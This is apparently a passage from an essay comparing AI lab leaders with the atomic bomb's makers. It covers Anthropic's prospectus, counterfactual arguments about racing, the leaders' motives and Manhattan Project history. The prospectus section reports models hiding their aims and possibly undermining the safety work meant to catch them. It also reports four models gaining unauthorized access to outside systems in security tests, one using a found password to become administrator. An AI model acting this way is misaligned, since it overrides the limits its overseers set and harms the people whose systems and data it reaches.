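The bomb's makers also faced a danger of this second kind. In the same letter to Fermi, Teller wrote that the danger of a hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior". The Franck Report had predicted an arms race. The famous calculation dealt with a different danger, which turned out not to exist, and nobody at Los Alamos calculated the chance that an arms race would end in nuclear war.

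### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The equivalent section in SpaceX's filing ran to 38 pages. Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan reports that the company acknowledged that some of its staff share this concern.

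Anthropic warns that a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to catch it, because its AI model Claude now writes much of the company's code and does a growing part of its research, including safety research. It says that models have become better at hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

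According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

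American law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could hurt the investment, and lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they tend to list every possible risk. A warning in such a document is weaker evidence of what Amodei privately believes than the same warning in an interview. The filing also gives no probability. But after this filing, Anthropic's directors can never plausibly claim that nobody had told them about the risk.

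Anthropic also told investors in the document that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. In a draft from the previous month, the company stressed that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive and admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

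### Does taking part lower the risk?

Amodei's defence is the counterfactual argument. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that what Anthropic does lowers the chance of collapse more than it raises it. Written out, taking part lowers the risk only if

P(catastrophe | we build) < P(catastrophe | we abstain)

Both sides include whatever everybody else does, and both must describe what the lab's choice would cause. Since Anthropic is building, the 10 to 25 percent is an estimate of the left-hand side, the risk if the lab builds. If the true figure is 20 percent, Anthropic has done a great deal of good if the risk would have been 25 percent without it, and enormous harm if the risk would have been 15 percent. Amodei could be right about the danger and still be wrong about whether Anthropic has reduced it.

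"Abstain" can also mean several things. Amodei could close the company, keep its safety researchers but stop training the most powerful models, or spend its money campaigning for regulation. It is easier to show that Anthropic's current course is better than closing the company than to show that it is better than the best of these options.

When Chang asked whether something Anthropic built might cause the collapse, Amodei compared the company to an airline. He said an airline could be ten times safer than all its competitors and still be unable to guarantee that its planes would never crash. Chang replied that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. Amodei answered, "25% is too high," according to The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*. He presumably meant too high for anyone to accept.

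The airline comparison leaves out the risk to people who aren't customers. A nervous traveller can avoid one airline's crashes by flying with a safer one, but a catastrophe from any AI lab could kill the customers of every lab, and people who use none. Suppose that one existing lab has a 10 percent chance of destroying everything, and a new lab ten times safer has a 1 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one lab is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9 percent. The safer lab has made the world slightly more dangerous, unless it also takes business from the first lab or persuades it to be more careful. To keep the total risk at 10 percent, it would have to reduce the first lab's risk to about 9 percent.

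Amodei does claim such an effect, which he calls a race to the top. He told Chang that after Anthropic began research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, Google DeepMind began doing it too. That is the right sort of evidence for his argument, but to settle the matter he would also need to estimate how much Anthropic's success has sped up its rivals, which is much harder.

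### Five careful labs

Several labs can each be right about their own effect on the risk and still increase it together. In an example with invented numbers, five equally careful labs could build advanced AI. If none of them does, slower developers elsewhere still leave a 4 percent risk of catastrophe. The first three labs to join start a race, adding 8, 6 and 4 percentage points to the risk, respectively. After that, chips and money limit the pace, so the other two labs add no further risk from racing. Each participating lab's safety work lowers the risk by one point.

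| Labs building | Added by the race | Removed by safety work | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 18 | 5 | 17% |

With all five labs building, the risk is 17 percent. Each lab head correctly reasons that if his lab alone dropped out, the risk would rise to 18 percent. Each can therefore truthfully say that he makes the world safer, given what the others are doing, even though together the five have raised the risk from 4 percent to 17 percent.

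If two labs left together, the risk would rise to 19 percent. It would not fall until three left, which would bring it to 16 percent. So a conscientious head of a lab in this example has good reason both to stay and to seek an agreement under which everybody leaves. He misunderstands his own argument if he uses his reason for staying as an excuse not to seek that agreement. The philosopher Derek Parfit described this kind of error in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because of what a group of people do together, even if no single act in the group makes things worse.

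The example also shows why the order of arrival matters. The first three labs raised the risk when they joined, and only the last two lowered it. A lab that can truthfully make the counterfactual argument today may not have been able to when it started. Altman wanted to start a lab so that Google would not get there first. Amodei told Chang that he left OpenAI because he had come to distrust its leaders, and he then founded another lab. In trying to be safer than an existing lab, each founder also gave the existing labs another competitor.

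If the risk with none of the five building were instead 20 percent, because careless companies or armies would do the work anyway, then all five together would be lowering it. People who make the inevitability argument are in effect claiming that the risk would be high even without the five. Amodei seems to believe this, since he expects new companies to fill any gap. Much depends on how quickly they would fill it, given how few organisations can afford to train the largest models.

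### Belief, alternatives and consent

A person knowingly accepts a grave risk only if he believes the risk is real and could choose not to take it. If the risk falls on other people, he also needs their agreement, or he is accepting it for them.

There is good evidence that Amodei believes the risk is grave. He has given the same range since 2023, when few people outside the industry had heard of him, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his January 2026 essay warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilisation. Critics say such warnings are marketing, but some of his staff have said similar things to their own detriment. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Hassabis speaks more mildly, and told the World Economic Forum's podcast that the world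 after AGI would be "uncharted territory". The evidence is weaker for Altman, because he has seldom connected his comparisons with the bomb to a particular danger.

By 1945, the physicists at Trinity mostly did not believe the test could ignite the air, so it would be wrong to say they knowingly risked the planet. Those who had read the Franck Report and still wanted to use the bomb on a city came closer to knowingly accepting a different risk, an arms race.

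AI leaders also have alternatives. A company can slow down, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model, and a founder can do something else. Most of them would prefer to stop the race, but no single company can do that. Amodei told Chang that he did not believe in shutting the technology down and that there was nothing wrong with working within a free enterprise system, which suggests that he is content with his choice.

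Neither the German nor the American account shows a leader consenting to the risk of a runaway chain reaction. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled telling Hitler that a chain reaction might get out of control, and wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling a glowing star. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no record that anyone told Roosevelt or Truman about the similar worry in the American project. Afterwards, Bethe reassured a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea was "extremely unlikely", Time reported.

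Anthropic has been far more open than that. But investors who read a warning in a prospectus can choose not to buy the shares, while the public can't opt out of living in a world with advanced AI. Governments usually limit such risks on the public's behalf. Britain's safety regulator, for instance, holds that an industry should normally add no more than one in 10,000 to a member of the public's annual risk of death. Hubinger's estimate works out at about one in 100 a year.

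## Does the comparison express a wish for historic importance?

Hassabis fairly clearly wants to do something of historic importance, since his biographer says he identifies with a fictional boy who has to save humanity. The evidence about Altman and Amodei is more mixed. Anyone who warns that his work could end civilisation is also saying that it is enormously important, so he may be speaking out of fear, vanity or both.

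### Taking credit for the sin

The physicists who built the bomb noticed a wish for historic importance in one another. In a 1947 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin". People around the world quoted the phrase, and it angered many who had worked at Los Alamos. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who knew Oppenheimer after the war, says in Jon Else's documentary *The Day after Trinity* that they thought they had done honest technical work to win the war. They felt Oppenheimer had no right "to weep in public for us".

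John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the plutonium bomb, used to say that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin, according to his friend Ulam's 1976 memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician*. A man who says he has blood on his hands is admitting a wrong, but he is also reminding people that he played a large part in it.

The joke is good, but neither von Neumann nor Ulam was a neutral judge of Oppenheimer. Von Neumann supported the hydrogen bomb and felt little guilt himself. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stanislaus Ulam’s Interview (1979)*, Ulam said he found Oppenheimer's way of talking pretentious and admitted that he hadn't known him very well. He suggested that Oppenheimer had doubted the hydrogen bomb because "revolutionaries often don't like subsequent revolutions," but then took most of it back, saying it was speculation because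 nobody can tell what other people's motives really are.

A person can also be both proud and modest. Bernstein (2007), in *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb*, points out that Teller refused to be called the father of the hydrogen bomb while fighting to deny Ulam a share of the credit. Oppenheimer often said he did not want to be known as the father of the atomic bomb, but after Hiroshima he was frequently proud of his part in it.

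Oppenheimer's brother Frank, who also worked on the bomb, gave a kinder account. He thought Robert "wanted to make a big difference". After the war, the brothers argued about how to do that. Frank wanted to teach the public about the bomb and the chances of cooperation, while Robert said there was no time and that he had to change things from within the government. AI leaders who say they can only make the technology safe by building it are taking Robert's side. After the 1954 hearing shut Robert out of government, he wanted to get back in. Frank wasn't sure why, but suggested that influence is hard to give up once you have had some.

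Dyson described an attraction to nuclear weapons that doesn't depend on having an audience. He had worked in the late 1950s on Project Orion, a plan for a spaceship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions, and he said he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself. He called it irresistible to a scientist. He was drawn to having the energy of the stars in his hands and being able to lift a million tons of rock into the sky. He thought this gave people "an illusion of illimitable power", and he blamed such "technical arrogance" for much of the trouble that followed. Hinton admitted to a milder form of the same attraction when he spoke of the sweetness of discovery.

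### Was Oppenheimer the god or the prince?

In the Bhagavad Gita, a god speaks the line that Oppenheimer quoted, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds," to persuade Arjuna, a prince who does not want to fight, to do his duty. Hijiya (2000), in *The Gita of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, argues that Oppenheimer took from the poem a personal code of doing his job because it was his job, not for the sake of any particular result. On that reading, he resembled the reluctant prince more than the god, and the quotation is weaker evidence for von Neumann's view than its grandiose wording suggests.

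Hijiya concedes that his evidence is circumstantial, because Oppenheimer rarely explained his motives, even in the papers that fill 117 feet of containers at the Library of Congress. The quotation's history is also uncertain. William Laurence, a New York Times reporter, later claimed that Oppenheimer had said it to him within hours of the Trinity test, but Laurence did not mention it in his 1945 reporting or in the book he published the next year. The earliest printed version Hijiya found is from 1948. Oppenheimer may well have thought of the line in the desert, but he had three years to consider its effect before that version appeared.

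A sense of duty can also be flattering if the duty is to direct the most important laboratory in the world. But the Gita asks people to give up any interest in reward, so it would be a strange book to choose for someone who mainly wanted credit.

### Nuclearism

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962 and later wrote about the people who built nuclear weapons and planned to use them. In *The Broken Connection* (1979), he used the term "nuclearism" for a passionate embrace of these weapons as an answer to the fear of death.

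Lifton thought people can bear knowing they will die because they feel part of something that will outlast them, such as their children, their religion or their work. He called this symbolic immortality. A weapon that could kill everyone threatens every form of it at once. Some people cope by attaching themselves to the weapon, since something that powerful might also be able to save them. They come to expect it to bring security, lasting peace or something close to salvation.

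Laurence, one of Lifton's main examples, wrote that watching the Trinity test was like witnessing "the Birth of the World" and continued to describe the bomb in the language of a religious convert. Lifton also discussed Teller's lifelong devotion to the hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's retreat from his wartime commitment.

These are interpretations of a few vivid cases, and Lifton had no comparison group. The theory is also hard to disprove, because physicists count as believers if they love the bomb and as lapsed believers if they turn against it. Laurence had a simpler reason to be enthusiastic, since he was writing the Manhattan Project's press releases at the time.

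Some AI leaders talk about AI as both destroyer and saviour. Amodei, who fears a catastrophe, wrote in a 2024 essay that AI might help double the human lifespan. Hassabis has said AI could help end disease. These hopes are poor evidence of nuclearism in Lifton's sense, because an AI model that is good at biology might cure people, which a hydrogen bomb cannot do. They would be better evidence if they stayed the same regardless of what the models turned out to be able to do.

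### Significance quest theory

Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, has an easier theory to test, which is that everybody wants to matter, both in their own eyes and in the eyes of people they respect. The wish becomes urgent when a person is humiliated or sees an unusual chance for glory. What they do next depends on a story about which acts deserve respect, and on the people around them who believe that story and reward those who live by it. Depending on the group, they might plant a bomb or nurse the sick.

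Kruglanski developed the theory to explain political violence. Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested it in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (2017), using data on 1,496 people who had become radicalized in the United States. They compared people who had used violence with people who had not, looking for signs of economic failure, such as trouble finding or keeping work, and social failure, such as broken relationships. Economic failure, social failure and having radicalized friends each predicted violence, but having radicalized relatives did not.

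Everyone in the database was already an extremist, so the study can't show what makes a person become one, and the correlation doesn't show that the losses caused the violence. David Webber and colleagues came closer to testing causes in *The Road to Extremism* (2018). They surveyed imprisoned militants in the Philippines and Sri Lanka and found that those who had felt more shame and humiliation had a stronger need for certainty, and that those with a stronger need for certainty tended to hold more extreme views. They then ran experiments with ordinary Americans, and the results were consistent with this.

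Researchers have since applied the theory beyond extremism. Jasko, Kruglanski and others studied peaceful political activists in Poland and found that those who drew more personal significance from their activism were more willing to make sacrifices for it. This is some evidence that the motive also works in respectable causes.

This research is hard to apply to the heads of AI labs. Most of it concerns people who have lost significance, while Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had successful careers before their companies became famous. They would have to be responding to the chance of glory, and there is less evidence that this motivates people. There seems to be no comparable study of AI researchers.

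A need that everybody has also can't explain why one ambitious man builds AI and another buys a football club. The theory is more useful here, because it explains the difference by the story each man believes and the circle he belongs to. Many people at AI labs believe that whoever builds AGI first will have great influence over the future. They hire and fund one another and, at Anthropic at least, read the same book about the atomic bomb. If the theory is right, an ambitious person in that circle will want to build AGI, but would want to be a safety inspector if his friends admired safety inspectors more.

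### Hassabis and "Ender's Game"

In Orson Scott Card's 1985 novel *Ender's Game*, military officers take a brilliant, lonely boy named Ender Wiggin to a school in space and train him to defend humanity against an alien species. He destroys the aliens' planet in what he believes is his final exam, and the officers then tell him the battle was real.

Sebastian Mallaby reports in his biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), that Hassabis identifies powerfully with Ender, the hero of *Ender's Game*. A story about a gifted child understandably appealed to Hassabis, who was playing competitive chess at six and won a place at Cambridge two years early (The Critic, *DeepMind delusion*, 2026). But many other clever children have loved the novel and have not gone on to build anything dangerous.

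But the story seems to have affected his plans. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre, where they would focus on building superintelligence safely. Mallaby describes this as a mixture of Ender's space station and Los Alamos, and says it came up in conversation from time to time. The comparison to Oppenheimer that frames the biography is Mallaby's, but Hassabis did have something like Los Alamos in mind as the right way to build AGI.

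Ender is a more flattering model than Oppenheimer in one respect. He plays the decisive part in history but stays innocent because the officers deceive him, whereas Oppenheimer knew what he was making. But Hassabis knows how the novel ends, so if he thinks of himself as Ender, he is identifying with someone who won by doing a terrible thing without understanding it.

Hassabis also talks about science in nearly religious terms, as a way of understanding the deepest mysteries of the universe. A person could do that without becoming famous. But he would like to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did, and it is hard to want that without caring at all how you rank against them.

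His decisions in 2014 are more informative. Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because, according to Mallaby, Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He gave up a good deal of control to Google in return for computing power and freedom from raising money. These choices make greed an unlikely motive, and they don't suggest that he needed to be in charge of everything. But someone who longed to do something historic would also have refused to work for a person who didn't see AI as especially important.

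The Critic's reviewer wonders whether Hassabis believes in AGI at all or is just selling it, and claims that few serious practitioners expect it soon. That claim was already doubtful in June 2026, and it looks more doubtful now that AI models do more of the labs' own research. Hassabis's refusal of Facebook's money also suggests that he believes what he says. The review does give one good reason to be cautious about his public statements. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with him, was dismayed at how easily he could dissemble in front of his employees.

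### The uranium on Altman's desk

When a reporter visited Altman for Forbes' *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future* (2026), a short black rod of uranium was standing upright on his desk. He keeps it with a collection of other historic innovations. He said it was depleted and wouldn't hurt anyone, and ran a Geiger counter over it to prove the point. (Depleted uranium is what remains after a plant has taken out most of the uranium-235, the part that a bomb needs.)

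Altman told the reporter that physicists had made a big discovery and unlocked "basically unlimited energy". A couple of decades after they theorized it was possible, he said, "they had made an atomic bomb. Just a crazy, fast thing." The work took even less time if one counts from the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the Trinity test.

He admires its speed. He treats the bomb as an achievement, as he did at his dinner with Metz, where he mentioned sharing Oppenheimer's birthday. At least in this passage, he doesn't mention the people it harmed. The rod fits a man who likes to keep reminders of great turning points in technology around him and would like to be responsible for another.

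Altman might have kept a piece of uranium on his desk even if he had never heard of Oppenheimer, because he has a long-standing interest in nuclear power. He chaired Oklo, a company that designs small reactors, until 2025, and invested heavily in Helion, which works on fusion.

Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. Some of his other investments stood to gain from AI, but he was already rich, so a wish to matter explains his hard work at OpenAI better than a wish for more money does.

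### Are the warnings advertising?

Many critics think a wish for historic importance is too generous an explanation, and that AI leaders describe their products as dangerous because it helps sell them. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but presents the effects as harmful instead of good. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds credits it with more power than its makers might be willing to claim.

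Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, who don't own the product. Altman and Amodei are accused of doing this to their own products. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a speaker says that telling people your product will kill everyone they love unless somebody regulates it is "a counterintuitively very good sales pitch", and an even better pitch for recruiting.

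Warning that a product is dangerous can help sell AI, though it would not help sell a car. AI customers are paying for ability, and a model capable enough to be dangerous is probably capable enough to do their accounts. The warning can also help recruit engineers, because telling them that their work may decide the future of humanity offers them a chance to matter. This appeal depends on their wish to be important, and it works best when the person making it shares that wish.

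In June 2026 a climate reporter made a more careful version of the accusation in The New Republic, comparing AI companies' proposals for regulation with oil companies' climate plans. Oil companies backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to impose, and kept lobbying against laws they disliked. Amodei had just proposed that the government should be able to block the release of models it considers too risky. The reporter thought such ideas had little chance while Donald Trump was president. If so, Amodei risked little by proposing them.

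The reporter concedes that Amodei may believe his warnings, and that he and Altman have been among the loudest voices on the danger, which oil executives never were. The reporter mainly objects that talk of gods and catastrophes makes the two men look like the only people who understand the technology well enough to say how to regulate it. Such talk also distracts from less dramatic problems, such as better scams, lost office jobs and children who never learn to read properly. The reporter ends by warning readers not to mistake the two men for "philosopher kings building a god". Dyson had likewise called Oppenheimer "a philosopher king in his own mind".

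Amodei's reply to the marketing charge is that withholding a model cost Anthropic revenue. That is the right kind of answer, because talk is cheap and lost sales are not. But a cynical company might also hold a model back if the publicity was worth more than the sales. Let R be the revenue lost, A the value of the publicity, and H the value that the head of the company puts on the harm he prevents. Then:

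- a pure salesman withholds the model if A > R
- a worried man withholds it if A + H > R

Withholding the model distinguishes the two only when R is greater than A but less than A + H. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out these figures for Mythos. The lost revenue may have been large, since customers would have paid a lot for Mythos. But the decision also made the model famous, and by June Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI to become the world's most valuable AI company, though its other products must explain much of that rise. Withholding Mythos did not ruin the company, and a patient salesman might also have withheld it.

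### How to tell fear, vanity and salesmanship apart

Most of what AI leaders say in public is consistent with all three motives. Some things would be more likely under one than another.

| What one might observe | Mainly afraid | Mainly wants to matter | Mainly selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns people in private who can do nothing for him | Likely | Likely, if they will be impressed | Unlikely |
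| Gives up money because of the danger | Likely | Quite likely | Only if the publicity repays it |
| Hands the lead to a more careful rival | Likely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Dwells on dull harms as well as vast ones | Likely | Less likely | Unlikely, if they put customers off |
| Picks a historical figure to identify with | One who warned or refused | One at the centre of events | Whichever suits the audience |

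Private remarks are useful evidence because people have less reason to perform in private. This is why Amodei's precautions with his early OpenAI memos look like real worry. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is weaker evidence than it seems, because Musk was very rich and feared AI, and Altman soon asked him for money.

A more revealing private email dates from September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing about who should run a proposed for-profit version of the organisation. Two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" in the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever had worked closely with Altman for almost two years and were not writing for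 the public. However, they were in the middle of a negotiation, and they only asked a question. Still, if people who knew him that well could not tell what he wanted, journalists should be careful about inferring his motives from a rod of uranium.

Whether someone makes a personal sacrifice is a good test for salesmanship, but a much worse way to tell fear from vanity. Hinton became far more famous by leaving Google. I don't think he left for that reason, but his resignation can't prove that he didn't. To rule out vanity, a person would have to give up importance, for example by joining somebody else's project in a lesser role.

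OpenAI once promised to do something like this. Its 2018 charter said that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It has never done so. The head of a lab can always argue that no rival has been careful enough or close enough, and one who wants to be historically important will find that argument particularly easy to believe.

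The choice of historical figure is the weakest of these signs, since it requires no sacrifice and an executive can prepare his answer. Amodei's preference for Szilard over Oppenheimer suggests fear somewhat more than vanity, because Szilard is less famous and spent much of his life warning people. But Szilard was also the first to see how a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb possible, so preferring him could also reflect vanity. None of the three men seems to have chosen Lise Meitner, who refused an invitation to work on the bomb.

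The evidence suggests that Hassabis believes in what he is doing and wants a major role in it. Amodei seems truly afraid, but he has also chosen the course that puts him at the centre of events. Altman is the hardest to judge, but his remarks about the bomb mostly express admiration for its scale and speed, which is more consistent with a wish for historic importance than with fear.

### A vain person can give a true warning

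Even if all three men love comparing themselves to the makers of the bomb, AI may still be as dangerous as they say. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

A person's motives do affect how much we can learn from his warning. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(he warns | danger is real) ÷ P(he warns | danger is not real)

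Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is very dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. An honest expert would warn you 90 percent of the time if the danger was real and 30 percent of the time if it wasn't, so his warning triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. A showman would warn you 90 percent of the time in either case, because he enjoys it, so his warning gives you no reason to raise or lower your estimate. You would have to learn about the danger from somebody else, such as a researcher with no stake in the company.

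After the war, Oppenheimer was famous and enjoyed his influence in Washington. He said people had asked him whether atomic bombs could one day kill 40 million Americans in the 20 largest towns in a single night, and he answered, "I am afraid that the answer to that question is yes." Von Neumann might have thought that Oppenheimer liked saying this, but by the 1960s the Soviet Union had the weapons for such an attack.

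Vanity does more to distort the next step in the argument, when leaders go from saying that AI is dangerous to saying that they should therefore be the ones to build it. They don't need a high opinion of themselves to believe that AI is dangerous. But the claim that they should build it depends on their being more careful than their rivals and influencing those rivals for the better, and leaders who want to matter have a strong motive to overestimate both.

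## What did the bomb's makers regret, and what did they not?

Few of the well-known physicists who built the atomic bomb said they regretted building it. Several regretted that the United States had dropped it on cities, or that they had kept working on it after Germany was out of the race to build one. Some were more troubled by the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer also regretted losing his influence over what the government did next. A person can have one of these regrets without the others, and von Neumann's joke about people who confess guilt to claim credit doesn't specify what they were confessing to.

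What the scientists wrote before Hiroshima is especially useful, because they didn't yet know how things would turn out.

### The German bomb that did not exist

In late 1943 Groves set up the Alsos mission, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far German physicists had got. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German uranium project. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who was the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Its physicists were still trying to make a reactor work, which Fermi had done in Chicago two years earlier. In April 1945 the team found the Germans' last experimental reactor in a cave in the village of Haigerloch, where it had never sustained a chain reaction.

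Goudsmit recalled in his memoirs that he told an American officer it was wonderful that Germany had no atomic bomb, since the United States would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

Most of the people building the bomb didn't hear about the papers Goudsmit had read in Strasbourg. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, almost six months after Goudsmit read the papers. Robert Wilson, who headed the research division at Los Alamos, remembered that people there learned only at the end of the war how little the Germans had done. Because of secrecy, many people who had joined the project out of fear of a German bomb didn't know that this reason for building one had gone.

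### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir of leaving the project, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words. Rotblat had thought he was helping to prevent a Nazi victory, and thousands of Russians were dying every day in the same cause. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to go home.

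The head of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove most of it, because the agents had invented conversations and given them dates. But he had broken a security rule by visiting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The intelligence chief let him leave on condition that he told nobody why. His official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

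The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. He is the only one we know of, but if others left on principle and gave a family reason, as he had to, the records would not show their real motive.

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. (Oppenheimer described the same order, technical work first and debate afterward, when he called the hydrogen bomb "technically sweet".) Others thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers.

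Rotblat saw these as the scientists with a social conscience. He thought they were a minority, and that most of their colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was writing forty years later and had made the opposite choice, so he may have judged those colleagues harshly. But he didn't claim to be better than them. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if the same situation arose.

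### Why the work went on

In early 1945 Wilson put up notices at Los Alamos for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget". People there called the bomb "the gadget". In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982), Wilson says Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with army intelligence. He held the meeting anyway, and about twenty people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

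Oppenheimer came too, and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations. The scientists agreed that it would be bad for the delegates to design the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. They also suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody had demonstrated it dramatically. They left the meeting in favour of finishing the bomb. Wilson later called this a "rationalization".

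The laboratory missed the deadline that this new reason implied. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, and delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the Trinity test. Wilson doesn't mention a second meeting to discuss whether the argument still held.

In *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960), the American Institute of Physics' transcript of an interview with the journalist Robert Cahn, Oppenheimer says that by then he was also anxious to hold the test before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in mid-July. He hoped that confidence in the bomb would make it easier for the Americans to discuss it with the Russians. Truman did mention a new weapon to Stalin, but Oppenheimer thought the exchange was "very trivial".

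He also explained to Cahn why somebody who disliked the bomb might still want the test to work. A failure would be fine if it happened because nature made such weapons impossible, but if the cause was badly cast explosives, the scientists would have misled their own government about what was coming. This is a respectable argument for doing the test properly, but it also meant that by July a physicist could want the bomb to go off without having any particular use for it in mind.

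Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, had been recruited by Wilson at Princeton and joined because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said that when Germany was defeated, it didn't occur to him to reconsider. He didn't blame himself for joining, but he thought he had acted immorally by forgetting why he had joined. After the Trinity test, he sat on a jeep playing drums while Wilson moped and called the bomb a terrible thing. Feynman reminded Wilson that he was the one who had got them all into it.

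Wilson celebrated Germany's surrender at a party where, his wife Jane remembered, he threw garbage cans around. In the first part of Else's *The Day after Trinity*, he says he would like to think he would have walked away then, and can't understand why he did not. He adds that he knew of nobody who left or suggested leaving. Rotblat had left more than four months earlier but wasn't allowed to say why, so Wilson had no example to follow.

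Being close to success also made it harder to stop. A sensible person ignores money already spent and weighs the benefit of finishing against the spending, labour and harm still to come. In 1942, only a threat as serious as a German bomb could justify building giant factories for a weapon that might not work. By the spring of 1945 the factories were running, so a much smaller benefit could justify the remaining work. But most of the harm the bomb might do also lay in the future, and anyone who counted only the remaining labour and money would have left it out.

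Franck and his colleagues expected officials to make the cruder argument that taxpayers who had paid for the bomb would want some return. The scientists answered that the United States had also made large stocks of poison gas, and that polls showed the public did not want to use it even to speed up victory.

### The advice before Hiroshima

The Interim Committee advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee concluded on 1 June 1945 that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton took the news back to his laboratory in Chicago, where James Franck, a German refugee who had won the Nobel Prize, formed a group to study the question. The group finished its report ten days later.

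Franck and his colleagues treated the use of the bomb mainly as a question of trust between countries. They thought that an agreement to prevent nuclear war was possible, but that other governments would distrust a country that had built such a weapon in secret and then suddenly used it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land in front of representatives of all the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, they thought the United States could use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after a warning to evacuate the target. They admitted that this might sound far-fetched.

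They also argued that even if no agreement was possible, the United States should delay the arms race that would follow for as long as it could, to build up its lead. Dropping the bomb would show every other country that it worked. They predicted that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

They predicted American opinion less accurately. They doubted that the public would support such indiscriminate killing if it understood what the bomb did. Gallup found in August 1945 that 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb, although most knew very little yet about its effects.

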